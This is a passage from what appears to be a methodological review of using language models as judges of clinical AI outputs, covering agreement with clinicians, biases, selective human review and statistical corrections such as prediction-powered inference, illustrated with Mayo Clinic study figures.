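| Choosing between two texts | 35 pairs of discharge summaries | 41.7% of winners | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Finding errors | Letters to cancer patients | Missed 10% of major or critical errors | 5% to 18% |

The 57.2% figure may overstate the disagreement, since it counts even a move from 4 to 5 as a change. On the nursing summaries, most judges were about as close to the experts' median as the human benchmark was. On the report summaries, every judge was further away, and the errors were mostly in the same direction. The chosen judge overrated the accuracy of report summaries by an average of 0.66 points and their brevity by 1.31 points. It underrated the thoroughness of nursing summaries by about a point. A hospital that relied on these ratings might overlook inaccurate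 report summaries and worry unnecessarily that nursing summaries were incomplete.

Each pair of discharge summaries had one written by a clinician and one by an AI. Experts preferred the clinician's version 84.6% of the time, but the judge preferred it only 66.3% of the time. Swapping the order of the two summaries made the six models reverse their choices on 17% to 34% of items, which an evaluator who shows each pair in only one order would not detect.

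#### Why unanimous experts made the gap look larger

The judges' ratings diverged most from the experts' on the items where all the experts agreed. This is partly because of the measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions of ratings and is usually scaled from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If all four experts rate a summary 4 and the judge rates it 5, the divergence is 1. If the experts instead give 3, 4, 4 and 5, the judge is still one point from their median, but its 5 matches one of their ratings, so the divergence falls to about 0.55.

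The judges' average error in points was slightly smaller when the experts agreed more, so the finding doesn't show that judges do worst on easy cases. Pakull and colleagues also think the judges drifted towards average ratings instead of following real differences between texts, which would hurt their performance most when every expert gives an extreme score. On pairs of summaries, the judges had low accuracy and high divergence when the experts were split, partly because the judges rarely declared a tie.

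Items on which all the experts agree still deserve separate attention. If four experts call a summary inaccurate and the judge calls it accurate, the mismatch is hard to explain as a reasonable difference of opinion.

### Why the studies disagree

The judges in these studies did quite different jobs, and that probably explains more of the disagreement than anything else.

| Study | What the judge decided | Reference standard |
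|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Whether a reply met criteria written for that case | Majority of physicians |
| Croxford and colleagues | Nine general qualities of a summary | Median of up to seven physicians |
| MedHELM | Accuracy, completeness and clarity on a five-point scale | Clinicians' ratings |
| Rouillard and colleagues | Four five-point ratings, with an answer key | Panel of two specialists |
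| Williams and colleagues | Eleven five-point ratings | Two clinicians' scores after discussion |
| Pakull and colleagues | Ratings, choices between pairs, and error checks | Consensus, or any serious error that either oncologist marked |

Judges seem to match clinicians more closely when the criteria leave them less clinical reasoning to do. A judge given a physician's criterion such as "explains how to monitor for low blood sugar" only has to find the explanation, while a judge rating possible harm from 1 to 5 has to work out what could go wrong and how bad it would be. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* supports this. Its ten-member jury decided only whether clinical summaries contained particular facts, and its kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. Collaco and colleagues also found high agreement for a Mayo Clinic judge that followed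 a decision tree with four defined categories.

Judges can still miss serious errors when a yes-or-no question is broad. The weakest of the Essen judges caught only 13% of the serious errors in letters when answering questions like "Does this section contain an error?" A list of specific criteria for what a reply should contain can also miss a dangerous statement that nobody anticipated.

#### Pooled results

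Pooling scores across criteria can also hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose clinicians rate four summaries 2, 2, 4 and 4 for accuracy and give all four a 5 for clarity. A judge gives every summary 3 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, so its accuracy scores don't distinguish the accurate summaries from the inaccurate ones. Yet the formula that Croxford and colleagues used gives an intraclass correlation of 0.89 across all eight pairs of scores. The correlation is high only because both the clinicians and the judge score clarity above accuracy.

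Croxford and colleagues chart the differences for each quality, but their headline figure combines all the qualities. Williams and colleagues reported each criterion separately, which made the failure on demographic bias easy to see. Readers could have missed it if they had published only an average.

#### Language, judge and instructions

Language is probably a smaller part of the explanation. Claude's average gap from the Rwandan clinicians was nearly the same in English and Kinyarwanda, so Kinyarwanda can't account for most of its failures. The Essen audit had no English comparison, so there is no way to tell how much German contributed to its poor result.

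The choice of judge matters, but the same judge can be lenient in one setting and strict in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most lenient judge in Rwanda, yet in South Africa it gave lower scores than the specialists did. The answer key may explain the lower scores, since it lets a judge mark down any departure from the experts' diagnosis. A correction that works in one setting could therefore make the scores worse in another.

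Adding instructions or examples to a judge's prompt can also make it less accurate. In Essen, adding the detailed scoring rules used to train the human raters increased every model's rating error. Adding examples reduced rating error for three of the models, but it also lowered the share of serious letter errors caught by one of the larger models by about 15 percentage points. According to *Artificial Authority*, a review of judges in healthcare, examples made GPT-4o worse in the study by Croxford and colleagues, although that study's best result came from o3-mini with five examples.

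Juries help in some of these studies but not others. They can cancel opposite biases, but not errors their members share. In the South African study, at least one judge badly underrated the danger of eight diagnoses, and a majority of the jury did so on five of them.

### Judges older than today's models

All these judges are older than the strongest models available in December 2026. GPT-4.1, o3-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025. The Essen audit left out the leading commercial models because European hospitals face limits on sending patient data to outside servers. The most common judge in the review by Li and colleagues was GPT-4o, a 2024 model used in 34 of the 134 studies.

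The review includes a few newer judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 agreed with experts on 66% of items in a task that involved matching biomedical terms to standard concepts. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered. That drop is worrying because a judge is most useful when there are errors to catch.

Current models would probably do better on many of these tests, especially where the older models lacked medical knowledge or read carelessly. A better model wouldn't fix other failures. In one South African case, the specialists considered a stroke diagnosis dangerous because doctors manage stroke differently in younger patients, but the jury never received the patient's age.

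Reasoning and extra medical training did not always make a judge better. In the Essen letters, a reasoning version of one Qwen model caught 62% of serious errors, while the ordinary version caught 90% with the same instructions. MedGemma, the only model with extra medical training, had the strongest bias towards whichever summary came first. Evaluators need to test a newer or more specialised judge on the task in question before using it.

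### Validating a judge locally

Local validation should start from the decision the scores will inform. Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft replies to patients. It wants a judge to find unsafe drafts and to help it choose between two versions of the system. Before anyone sees a result, the hospital writes down its criteria, as specific yes-or-no questions where possible, and the error it can tolerate on each. It might require the judge to flag at least 90% of unsafe drafts and no more than 10% of safe ones. It also fixes the judge's model version, instructions and settings.

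The hospital then chooses the clinicians who provide the reference standard and decides how to combine their views. In Essen, a section of a letter counted as faulty if either of two oncologists marked a major or critical error. That rule suits a safety check, where missing a failure is worse than raising a false alarm. A majority vote or a discussion may be better for qualities such as clarity.

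The test items should not have been used to write or adjust the judge's instructions. They should come from the hospital's own patients, in every language those patients use. The number of unsafe replies in the test matters more than the total number of replies. If a judge catches all 29 unsafe replies in a test, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that it catches more than 90% of such replies. If the judge misses one, the test needs 46 unsafe replies to support the same conclusion.

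If 4% of replies are unsafe, a hospital needs a random sample of about 725 replies to find 29 unsafe ones. It can add known failures from complaints and incident reports, or ask clinicians to write unsafe replies. It should report results on these additions separately, because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

At least two clinicians should score the same items without seeing the judge's verdicts, so that the hospital can compare the judge with a colleague as well as with the reference standard. The results should then show, for each criterion:

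- the number of missed failures and false alarms, with confidence intervals
- whether the judge tends to score higher or lower than the clinicians
- separate figures for each language, for short and long replies, and for each system that wrote them
- separate figures for items on which the clinicians agreed and items on which they were split

The hospital should also run the judge several times on the same items and, if the judge compares pairs, present each pair in both orders.

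Someone then needs to read the disagreements, since the clinicians may be wrong. One South African panel marked down a diagnosis for leaving out tuberculosis, even though it was on the list. But if clinicians reconsider only the items on which the judge disagreed with them, every change of mind will make the judge look better, so they should also reconsider a random sample of the agreements.

The last test is whether the hospital would make the same decision with the judge's scores as with the clinicians'. Suppose the judge and the clinicians both score 200 replies from each version of the system.

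| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians pass | 184 (92%) | 168 (84%) |
| Judge passes | 178 (89%) | 182 (91%) |
| Judge and clinicians agree | 186 (93%) | 178 (89%) |

The judge agrees with the clinicians on 91% of all replies but still picks the wrong version. It passes 18 of version B's 32 bad replies, perhaps because B's replies are longer. A judge that was equally strict with both versions could have agreed with the clinicians less often and still led to the right choice.

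The hospital can accept the judge for only some criteria. A judge that reliably finds wrong doses but never detects demographic bias can screen for dosing errors while clinicians continue to assess bias. If the judge fails on a criterion the hospital needs, someone can rewrite its instructions and test it again on new items.

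## Choosing which scores to hold for review

An evaluator who can't have clinicians confirm every score has to choose which ones to hold for review. Evaluators usually hold a score if a mistake could harm a patient, the judge is known to be weak on the criterion, the judge gave the item a failing score, the judge reported low confidence, or several judges disagreed.

An evaluator can test any of these rules on items that clinicians have already labelled, measuring the share of items the rule sends to a person and the share of the judge's errors it finds. A rule that finds 70% of the errors by sending 20% of the items saves clinicians a lot of reading, while one that finds only 20% of the errors with the same number of items does no better than picking at random.

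### Possible harm and weak criteria

Holding scores for review based on possible harm makes sense even if the judge is equally accurate on every topic, because a wrong score for a reply about blood thinners matters more than one for a reply about when to shower. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 studies and proposes a framework with three tiers of clinical risk.

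Each item needs a risk rating, and the judge may be bad at assigning one. None of the 49 studies tested whether judges rate severity as clinicians do. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had judges look for missing information in answers to patients' questions. When the researchers added examples and more detailed instructions to the prompts, the judges overlooked fewer omissions but rated more of them as unimportant. With the simplest rating scale, the share of missed failures that came from rating an omission as unimportant rose by 27 percentage points. It is safer to assign risk from the patient's question, before any judge receives the reply, using a fixed list that might include medication doses and emergency symptoms.

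A fixed list will still miss dangers in ordinary-looking questions. In one example from DeLucia and colleagues, an answer about lifting weights in pregnancy left out advice to avoid weights that could drop on the abdomen. A list of drugs and emergencies would probably not have held that score for review.

Validating a judge separately on each criterion, as *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends, shows which criteria to leave to people. Completeness may be one of them. DeLucia and colleagues measured how well three judges (Llama 3.3, OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 Mini) separated complete from incomplete answers, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen incomplete answer worse than a randomly chosen complete one, so guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored from 0.49 to 0.66. To find 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read 90%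 to 92% of all the answers, so the judges' scores did not help in choosing what to review. Newer judges may do better.

Holding scores where the judge has a known weakness covers only the weaknesses that someone has looked for. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a panel of three automated judges classified how AI models responded to pressure from simulated emergency patients. The panel agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians on whether a model had given in, with kappas of 0.96 and 0.94. But it never used the label "avoidance" in 95 conversations, although one clinician applied it to 5.3% of them and the other to 10.5%. An evaluator who validated only the main outcome would not know to hold scores for possible avoidance.

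### Failing scores

Reviewing only the judge's failing scores catches false alarms but not missed failures, so whether it is a good use of time depends on which error the judge makes more often.

The judge in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* was too strict. Out of 1,200 responses, it gave the top score to only two that a panel of radiologists considered inaccurate, but marked as ambiguous 102 that the panel accepted. Those 102 made up almost 90% of its disagreements with the panel, so a radiologist who reviewed only the flagged responses would have corrected most of the judge's errors.

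Holding failing scores for review accomplishes very little when the judge is lenient. A judge that always answered "met" would produce no failing scores to review. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five judges with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians had marked 77% as met. The larger open models agreed with the physicians almost perfectly on those decisions but did badly on the criteria that physicians had marked as not met.

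Llama, one of the judges that DeLucia and colleagues tested, flagged only about 40 of 1,281 answers as incomplete when it used the simplest scale, although about 990 were incomplete. A clinician could have quickly checked those 40 flags, found nearly all of them correct and wrongly concluded that the judge was reliable.

### Confidence and disagreement

An evaluator can ask a judge how confident it is in each score and hold the low-confidence ones for review, but stated confidence is often a weak predictor of whether the verdict is right. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this on general text, with judges choosing the better of two chatbot answers or summaries. GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence separated its correct verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.55 on both test sets, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) reported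 AUCs between 0.48 and 0.50 for a small Qwen model on three test sets.

The probability that a model assigns to its own verdict is usually a better signal. For GPT-4-turbo it gave AUCs of 0.64 and 0.73, but some providers don't let users see these probabilities. Either signal will miss confident errors. A judge that lacks information about a drug interaction can still be highly confident in a wrong verdict, and so can one that is biased towards whichever answer comes first.

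Collaco and colleagues want physicians to review the Mayo judge's uncertain and safety-sensitive cases. They don't report how many of the judge's 85 errors came with low confidence or a safety concern, so it is unclear how many this rule would have found.

Disagreement between automated judges is a somewhat better way to choose which scores to hold for review. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* tested this method with four judges from different companies. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message and assessed whether the AI's reply dealt properly with the missing text. Two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the replies, and the stricter one failed 24.

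| Judges' votes | Replies | Stricter clinician failed | More lenient clinician failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four failed the reply | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The judges were split | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| All four passed the reply | 31 | 8 | 5 |

Reviewing the 13 split votes would take about a quarter of the reading and find 10 replies that the stricter clinician considered bad. It would miss eight others that this clinician considered bad but every judge passed. The other clinician considered most of the replies with split votes acceptable.

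The judges also agreed with each other most where they were too lenient. On prompts that lacked necessary information, they were unanimous 88% of the time and passed replies 27 percentage points more often than the human consensus did. On administrative and rewriting tasks, they were unanimous only 56% of the time, but the gap was 3 points. The sample is small, with only eight administrative replies in the human comparison. Even so, reviewing only split votes would have sent people disproportionately to the tasks where the judges' overall pass rate was closest to the human consensus.

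Li, Akhtar and colleagues explain that judges can make the same errors because models that share training data also share gaps in knowledge. Of the 49 studies they reviewed, 27 used only GPT models as judges. Choosing judges from different developers should help, but it did not prevent the eight shared errors above.

The five grounds therefore find different errors.

| Ground | What a reviewer can find | What a reviewer will not see |
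|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Errors on topics listed in advance as dangerous | Dangerous replies to ordinary-looking questions |
| Weak criterion | Errors of a kind that validation revealed | Weaknesses that nobody tested for |
| Failing score | False alarms | All missed failures |
| Low confidence | Borderline items, if confidence tracks accuracy | Confident errors |
| Disagreement between judges | Errors that only some judges make | Errors that all the judges share |

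Harm and the judge's known weaknesses are the safest criteria to start with, because they don't depend on the judge recognising its own mistakes. An evaluator should add confidence or disagreement as a criterion only after checking, on labelled items, that it finds a large share of the failures the judge missed.

### Selective evaluation

Selective evaluation turns a confidence value into a referral rule with a limit on the error rate. Jung and colleagues developed a version for judges that compare two texts. A hospital could apply the same steps to pass-or-fail scores:

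1. Run the judge on a random sample of items and record a confidence value for each verdict.
2. Have clinicians label the same items without seeing the verdicts.
3. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among accepted scores, such as 10%.
4. Start with a very high confidence threshold and count how many verdicts it accepts and how many of those are wrong. Calculate an upper limit for the true error rate.
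5. Lower the threshold step by step, and keep the last one before the upper limit exceeds 10%.
6. On new items, accept the scores at or above that threshold and refer the rest to a person.

The upper limit in step 4 allows for luck in the sample. If a threshold accepts n verdicts and k of them are wrong, the limit is the largest error rate R for which

P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

The evaluator will accept a risk of δ that the true rate is above the limit. Suppose clinicians label 500 replies and δ is 5%.

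| Confidence threshold | Scores accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 11.1% |

The hospital would choose a threshold of 0.90. The lowest threshold has an observed error rate of 8%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 10%. At 0.90, 40% of the judge's scores stand without review, and clinicians review the other 60%.

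Jung and colleagues got a better confidence value by running the judge several times, each time with example judgements from a different human annotator, and averaging the probabilities. This raised GPT-4-turbo's AUC to 0.72 and 0.76. They also sent uncertain items to a stronger judge before leaving them without a verdict. With a target of 90% agreement with people on summaries, their method kept 55.7% of the verdicts and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. Accepting every verdict to which GPT-4 assigned a probability of at least 90% met the target in only 42.0% of runs.

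The people who labelled the chatbot comparisons also disagreed more about the items the method declined to score. On average, 82% of them shared the majority view on those items, compared with 90% on the items it scored. The items a hospital refers to clinicians will therefore probably be harder for them too.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the labelled items come from the same source as the new ones. If a hospital labels English replies to surgical patients, the threshold may fail on Polish replies or after an update to the assistant. Jung and colleagues tested one such change by setting thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applying them to answers from another. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging, but a new language or specialty could be a much larger change.

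The guarantee is also an average over all accepted scores. It doesn't apply to each score, each criterion or each group of patients, and it treats a missed failure and a false alarm as equally bad. If 4% of replies are unsafe, a judge that confidently passes every reply meets a 10% error limit without sending any of them for human review.

A hospital can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for passing scores, with a limit on missed failures among the accepted ones that is well below the share of all replies that are unsafe. This takes many more labels. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted passing scores are missed failures, clinicians would have to label at least 299 of them and find no errors.

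The guarantee covers agreement with the clinicians who supplied the labels. If they tend to overlook a certain kind of error, the accepted scores can be wrong in the same way.

#### Later methods

*SCOPE* also compares two texts. It shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the probabilities, so a judge that picks a text only because it comes first is treated as uncertain. Its rule for accepting scores is looser than the one in the table above. With a 10% limit and 200 accepted verdicts, it permits 19 errors in the labelled sample instead of 12, but its guarantee is weaker. The error rate will be at most 10% on average across many possible labelled samples, so a hospital, which has only one sample, could have a higher rate.

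*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies selective evaluation to correct-or-incorrect verdicts, which are closer to most clinical scores. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and a second threshold determines whether to accept the new verdict. On one set of general knowledge questions, with a 20% error limit, searching raised the share of verdicts one judge could keep from 7% to 82%.

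A 20% error rate would be too high for most safety checks, but under stricter limits the judges kept few of their verdicts. With a 5% limit, no judge kept more than 2% of its verdicts on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The judges were small models, so a stronger one would probably keep more. The researchers also determined correctness mainly by having another language model compare answers with a reference answer, and they did not have people review the referred items. The study therefore can't show how much human review would improve the scores.

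### Judges that rarely abstain

A simpler idea is to let the judge refer items itself by abstaining. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges abstain when given the option. Five AI models each filled in the missing term in 3,800 German medical flashcards, producing 19,000 answers. Ten physicians and nine judges labelled answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide.

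Physicians abstained more as the questions became harder, with the median rate rising from 2.7% on the easiest to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. The two that agreed most with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained.

These two judges still made mistakes. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians labelled, Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' consensus on about 12% of answers. A rule that referred only abstentions would have sent none of those answers to a physician. The two judges that abstained most, at 6.4% and 4.2%, agreed least with the physicians, and they abstained about as often on easy questions as on hard ones.

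This is strong evidence against relying on a judge to refer its own difficult cases, but weaker evidence against selective evaluation, because a judge that always gives a verdict may still assign lower probabilities to its wrong verdicts. Philipp and colleagues did not test a threshold on those probabilities. They also ran the judges with little or no reasoning and told them to abstain only if they lacked expertise, which is different from asking whether a verdict might be wrong.

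To show that referral works, a study would need to report how the error rate among accepted scores changes as the judge refers more items. It would also need to show that the referred items contain more errors than the rest, and that physicians correct those errors.

### The Mayo Clinic study

The Mayo Clinic study provides enough detail to work out what different review rules would do. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients at sites in Minnesota and Florida had 1,285 exchanges with the assistant. The researchers refined the judge's instructions on 132 simulated questions before the study and did not change them during it.

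| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 878 | 35 | 913 |
| Judge: incorrect | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 928 | 357 | 1,285 |

In 23 of the 35 missed failures, the judge rated a bad reply to a question within the assistant's remit as good. In seven, the judge treated a question within the remit as outside it and marked the assistant's handling as correct. In the other five, the assistant wrongly engaged with something outside its remit, and the judge classed the exchange as a good answer to a suitable question.

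Physicians accepted all 50 of the falsely flagged replies as good answers. Collaco and colleagues read these replies to find out why the judge had flagged them. The judge flagged 25 for not being complete or specific enough, for example about timing or technique, and ten for generic or overcautious advice to seek emergency care. It flagged the rest for poorly matched evidence (seven), confusing advice about recovery times (five) and missing safety warnings (three). Many of these criticisms are reasonable, so a reviewer may find useful improvements even in replies that should pass.

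The researchers did not publish a similar analysis of the 35 failures the judge missed, which matter more for safety. Without it, a hospital can't tell whether they included dangerous medication advice or were mostly minor gaps, or whether they would have been held for review on any of the grounds above.

The assistant and the judge also used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the German benchmark, that model accepted its own answers at least 7.9 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. In the Mayo results, the judge was slightly stricter overall than the physicians, but the shared model could still explain some of the missed failures.

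### How partial review can make the total worse

Suppose the hospital has reviewers check only some of the Mayo scores, and that they always reach the same verdicts as the study's physicians.

| Scores that reviewers check | Scores checked | Wrong scores left | Reported accuracy | Distance from the physicians' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85 | 71.1% | 1.2 points too low |
| Failing scores only | 372 | 35 | 74.9% | 2.7 points too high |
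| Passing scores only | 913 | 50 | 68.3% | 3.9 points too low |
| All | 1,285 | 0 | 72.2% | None |

Checking the 372 failing scores corrects all 50 false alarms, which raises the number of replies counted as correct from 913 to 963. The 35 missed failures are still counted as correct, and the false alarms no longer offset them. The hospital has fixed more than half of the wrong scores, but its estimate of the assistant's accuracy is now more than twice as far from the truth.

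Checking only the 913 passing scores has the opposite effect, lowering the total to 68.3%. Reviewers find all 35 missed failures, which is valuable for patients, but the 50 false alarms remain. This takes almost two and a half times as much work as checking the failing scores, and it produces the least accurate total.

The reason is that the error in the total depends on the difference between the two kinds of mistake:

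error in the total = (missed failures − false alarms) / number of items

In the Mayo study, the two kinds of mistake partly cancel, leaving a net error of (35 − 50) / 1,285, or −1.2 percentage points. Reviewing only one side removes one kind of mistake and leaves nothing to offset the other. If neither kind is at least twice as common as the other, reviewing either side alone will make the total less accurate.

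Reviewing only a judge's flagged responses, or only its unflagged ones, can help when mistakes are much more common in that group. The strict radiology judge wrongly flagged 102 acceptable responses and had two serious misses. Counting only those mistakes, reviewing its flags would change the measured share of accurate responses from 8.3 points too low to 0.2 points too high. An evaluator can't know which group has more mistakes until clinicians have labeled some responses from both.

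Holding low-confidence scores for review can cause the same problem less visibly. If the Mayo judge had reported low confidence on 40 of its 50 false alarms and 10 of its 35 missed failures, reviewing those items would have cut the number of wrong scores from 85 to 35. But with 25 missed failures and 10 false alarms left, reported accuracy would have been 73.4%, which is 1.2 points too high instead of 1.2 points too low.

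Reviewing only the failing scores can also distort a comparison between two assistants. Suppose each gives 800 good replies out of 1,000, but the judge passes 20 of the first assistant's bad replies and 60 of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer answers. After clinicians review the failing scores and correct any errors, the first assistant scores 82% and the second 86%, although they are equally good.

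A hospital can still use selective review to find and repair bad replies. It should correct the item scores for those replies, but recompute the total from the corrected scores only if it also checks a random sample of the scores it did not select.

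## Checking a random sample and correcting the total

An evaluator can get a reliable total without having clinicians confirm every score. Clinicians can review a random sample to estimate how far off the judge's average is. When every item has the same chance of selection, the judge's mistakes appear in the sample about as often as in the whole batch, including kinds nobody thought to look for. If items are instead picked for failing scores or low confidence, as in the previous section, the mistakes found may not be representative of the batch.

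A random sample can't confirm the score of an item that nobody reviewed. Suppose physicians had reviewed only 200 of the 1,285 Mayo exchanges, chosen at random. They would probably have found five or six of the judge's 35 missed failures, leaving about 30 bad replies with passing scores. The hospital would know roughly how many remained, but not which ones. If the judge passed an unreviewed reply about a blood thinner, the hospital would know only that about 4% of all passing scores in the batch were wrong. The rate for medication questions could be much higher.

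### Deriving the correction

For any batch, simple arithmetic gives

average clinician score = average judge score + average of (clinician score − judge score)

The evaluator already knows the judge's average, because the judge scored everything. Only the last term needs clinicians, and a random sample can estimate it:

corrected total = judge's average over all items + average of (clinician score − judge score) over the reviewed items

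If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the clinician's score minus the judge's is 0 when they agree, +1 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed failure. Suppose the 200 Mayo reviews revealed eight false alarms and five missed failures, about what one would expect. The correction is then (8 − 5) / 200, or 1.5 percentage points, which raises the judge's 71.1% to 72.6%. The physicians' figure for all 1,285 was 72.2%.

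A different 200 would give a slightly different answer. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance error, is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of reviews. In the full Mayo table, 85 of the 1,285 differences are not zero and they add up to 15, so

variance = 85/1,285 − (15/1,285)² = 0.066

standard error = √(0.066 / 200) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

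The hospital could instead ignore the judge and report the share of the 200 replies that physicians passed. The standard error would then be √(0.722 × 0.278 / 200), or 3.2 points. Without the judge, the hospital would need about 600 reviews to get the same standard error as 200 reviews with it. The judge helps here because it disagrees with the physicians much less often than the assistant fails, so the differences between the judge's and physicians' scores vary less than the physicians' scores do.

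A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the hospital in this example would report roughly 69% to 76%. That range may be narrow enough to monitor an assistant, but it is too wide to detect a two-point decline.

#### This batch or future patients

The 200 reviews cover 16% of the Mayo exchanges, but the calculation so far treats them as a tiny part of a very large batch, which overstates the standard error. The finite-population correction multiplies the standard error by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), where N is the number of items and n the number of reviews. It reduces the 1.8 points to 1.7 and the 3.2 to 2.9. If physicians reviewed every exchange, the standard error would be zero.

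This reduction is valid only if the total describes just these 1,285 exchanges. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a publication from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A hospital deciding whether to keep an assistant usually cares about future patients. For that purpose, the 1,285 exchanges are a sample, and the standard error with 200 reviews rises to about 2.1 points. Even that is probably too low, because the exchanges came from only 112 patients, and one patient's questions tend to resemble each other.

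### Prediction-powered inference

The correction is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. The method also gives confidence intervals for quantities such as medians and regression coefficients. For an average, the idea is much older than language models. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) identifies the method with a standard tool of survey sampling.

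The great advantage of this method is that it needs no assumption about the judge's accuracy. An inaccurate judge widens the confidence interval but doesn't bias the estimate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds the condition that the predictions must be independent of the labelled sample. As with validation, the judge's instructions must therefore be final before the reviews begin, or the measured correction may be too small.

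A weak judge can make the simple correction noisier than clinicians' scores alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected total = clinicians' average in the sample + λ × (judge's average over all items − judge's average in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the correction above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The method chooses λ from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible, so the result is essentially never worse than using clinicians alone. For the Mayo judge, the best λ is about 0.83, which reduces the standard error only from 1.8 to 1.7 points. The choice of λ matters more when the judge is poor or failures are rare.

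The same formulas work for ratings. A judge's 4 may correspond to a clinician's 3.2, and its 5 to a clinician's 4.8, so using one weight for the whole scale can waste information. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which estimating the average true score separately for each judge rating gave narrower intervals. This step is optional, because all the corrected intervals were valid with or without it.

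### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

An older method comes from disease screening, where researchers have to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here the "test" is the judge and the "disease" is a correct reply. Sensitivity is then the share of correct replies that the judge passes, and specificity the share of incorrect replies that it fails. The judge's pass rate mixes the correct replies it passes with the incorrect ones it wrongly passes:

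judge's pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the Mayo table, the pass rate is 0.7105, sensitivity is 878/928 or 0.9461, and specificity is 322/357 or 0.9020. The estimate is 0.6125 / 0.8481, or 72.2%. This necessarily matches the physicians' figure because both error rates come from the same table as the pass rate. The match confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence that the method works with less information.

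In practice, evaluators estimate the error rates from a smaller set of labelled items. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the judge's pass rate and its error rates. With 200 random reviews of the Mayo batch, the paper's variance formula implies a standard error of about 2.1 points, slightly larger than the difference method's.

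The gap grows quickly as the judge gets worse, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge, 0.85 for the Mayo judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. Chen and colleagues tried both methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, using judges with a J of 0.14 to 0.46 and human labels for 10% of the votes. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which is almost useless for estimating a percentage, while weighted prediction-powered intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

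#### When the error rates come from elsewhere

Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan–Gladen works better when the labelled items have a different share of correct answers from the new batch. Suppose a hospital measures the Mayo judge's errors on the current assistant, then installs a new version that is right 90% of the time. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will pass 86.1% of the new replies. Rogan–Gladen corrects this to 90%. Adding the old 1.2-point correction gives only 87.3%, which is too low because the better assistant produces more correct replies that the judge can wrongly fail and fewer incorrect ones that it can wrongly pass.

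The judge's specificity may not stay the same if the assistant improves. A better assistant probably makes fewer blatant errors, and a judge that catches those may miss the subtle ones that remain. The hospital would then be relying on a specificity figure that is too high.

Error rates measured on other data can also make a good total worse. Suppose the hospital measured specificity on errors that clinicians had planted in replies, and the judge caught 98% of them. Correcting the Mayo pass rate with that figure gives 74.6%, which is further from the truth than the judge's uncorrected 71.1%. The standard error would not reveal the problem, because it covers only chance variation in the labelled set.

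An evaluator who can only bound the judge's error rates could use the approach in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which builds those bounds into the estimate. But when clinicians can review a random sample of the batch itself, the difference method is simpler and safer because it doesn't require the judge to behave the same way elsewhere.

### How many reviews a judge can save

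With the Mayo judge's scores, each human review was worth about three without them. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the system it scores, even the best possible correction makes each human label worth at most two, however many items the judge scores.

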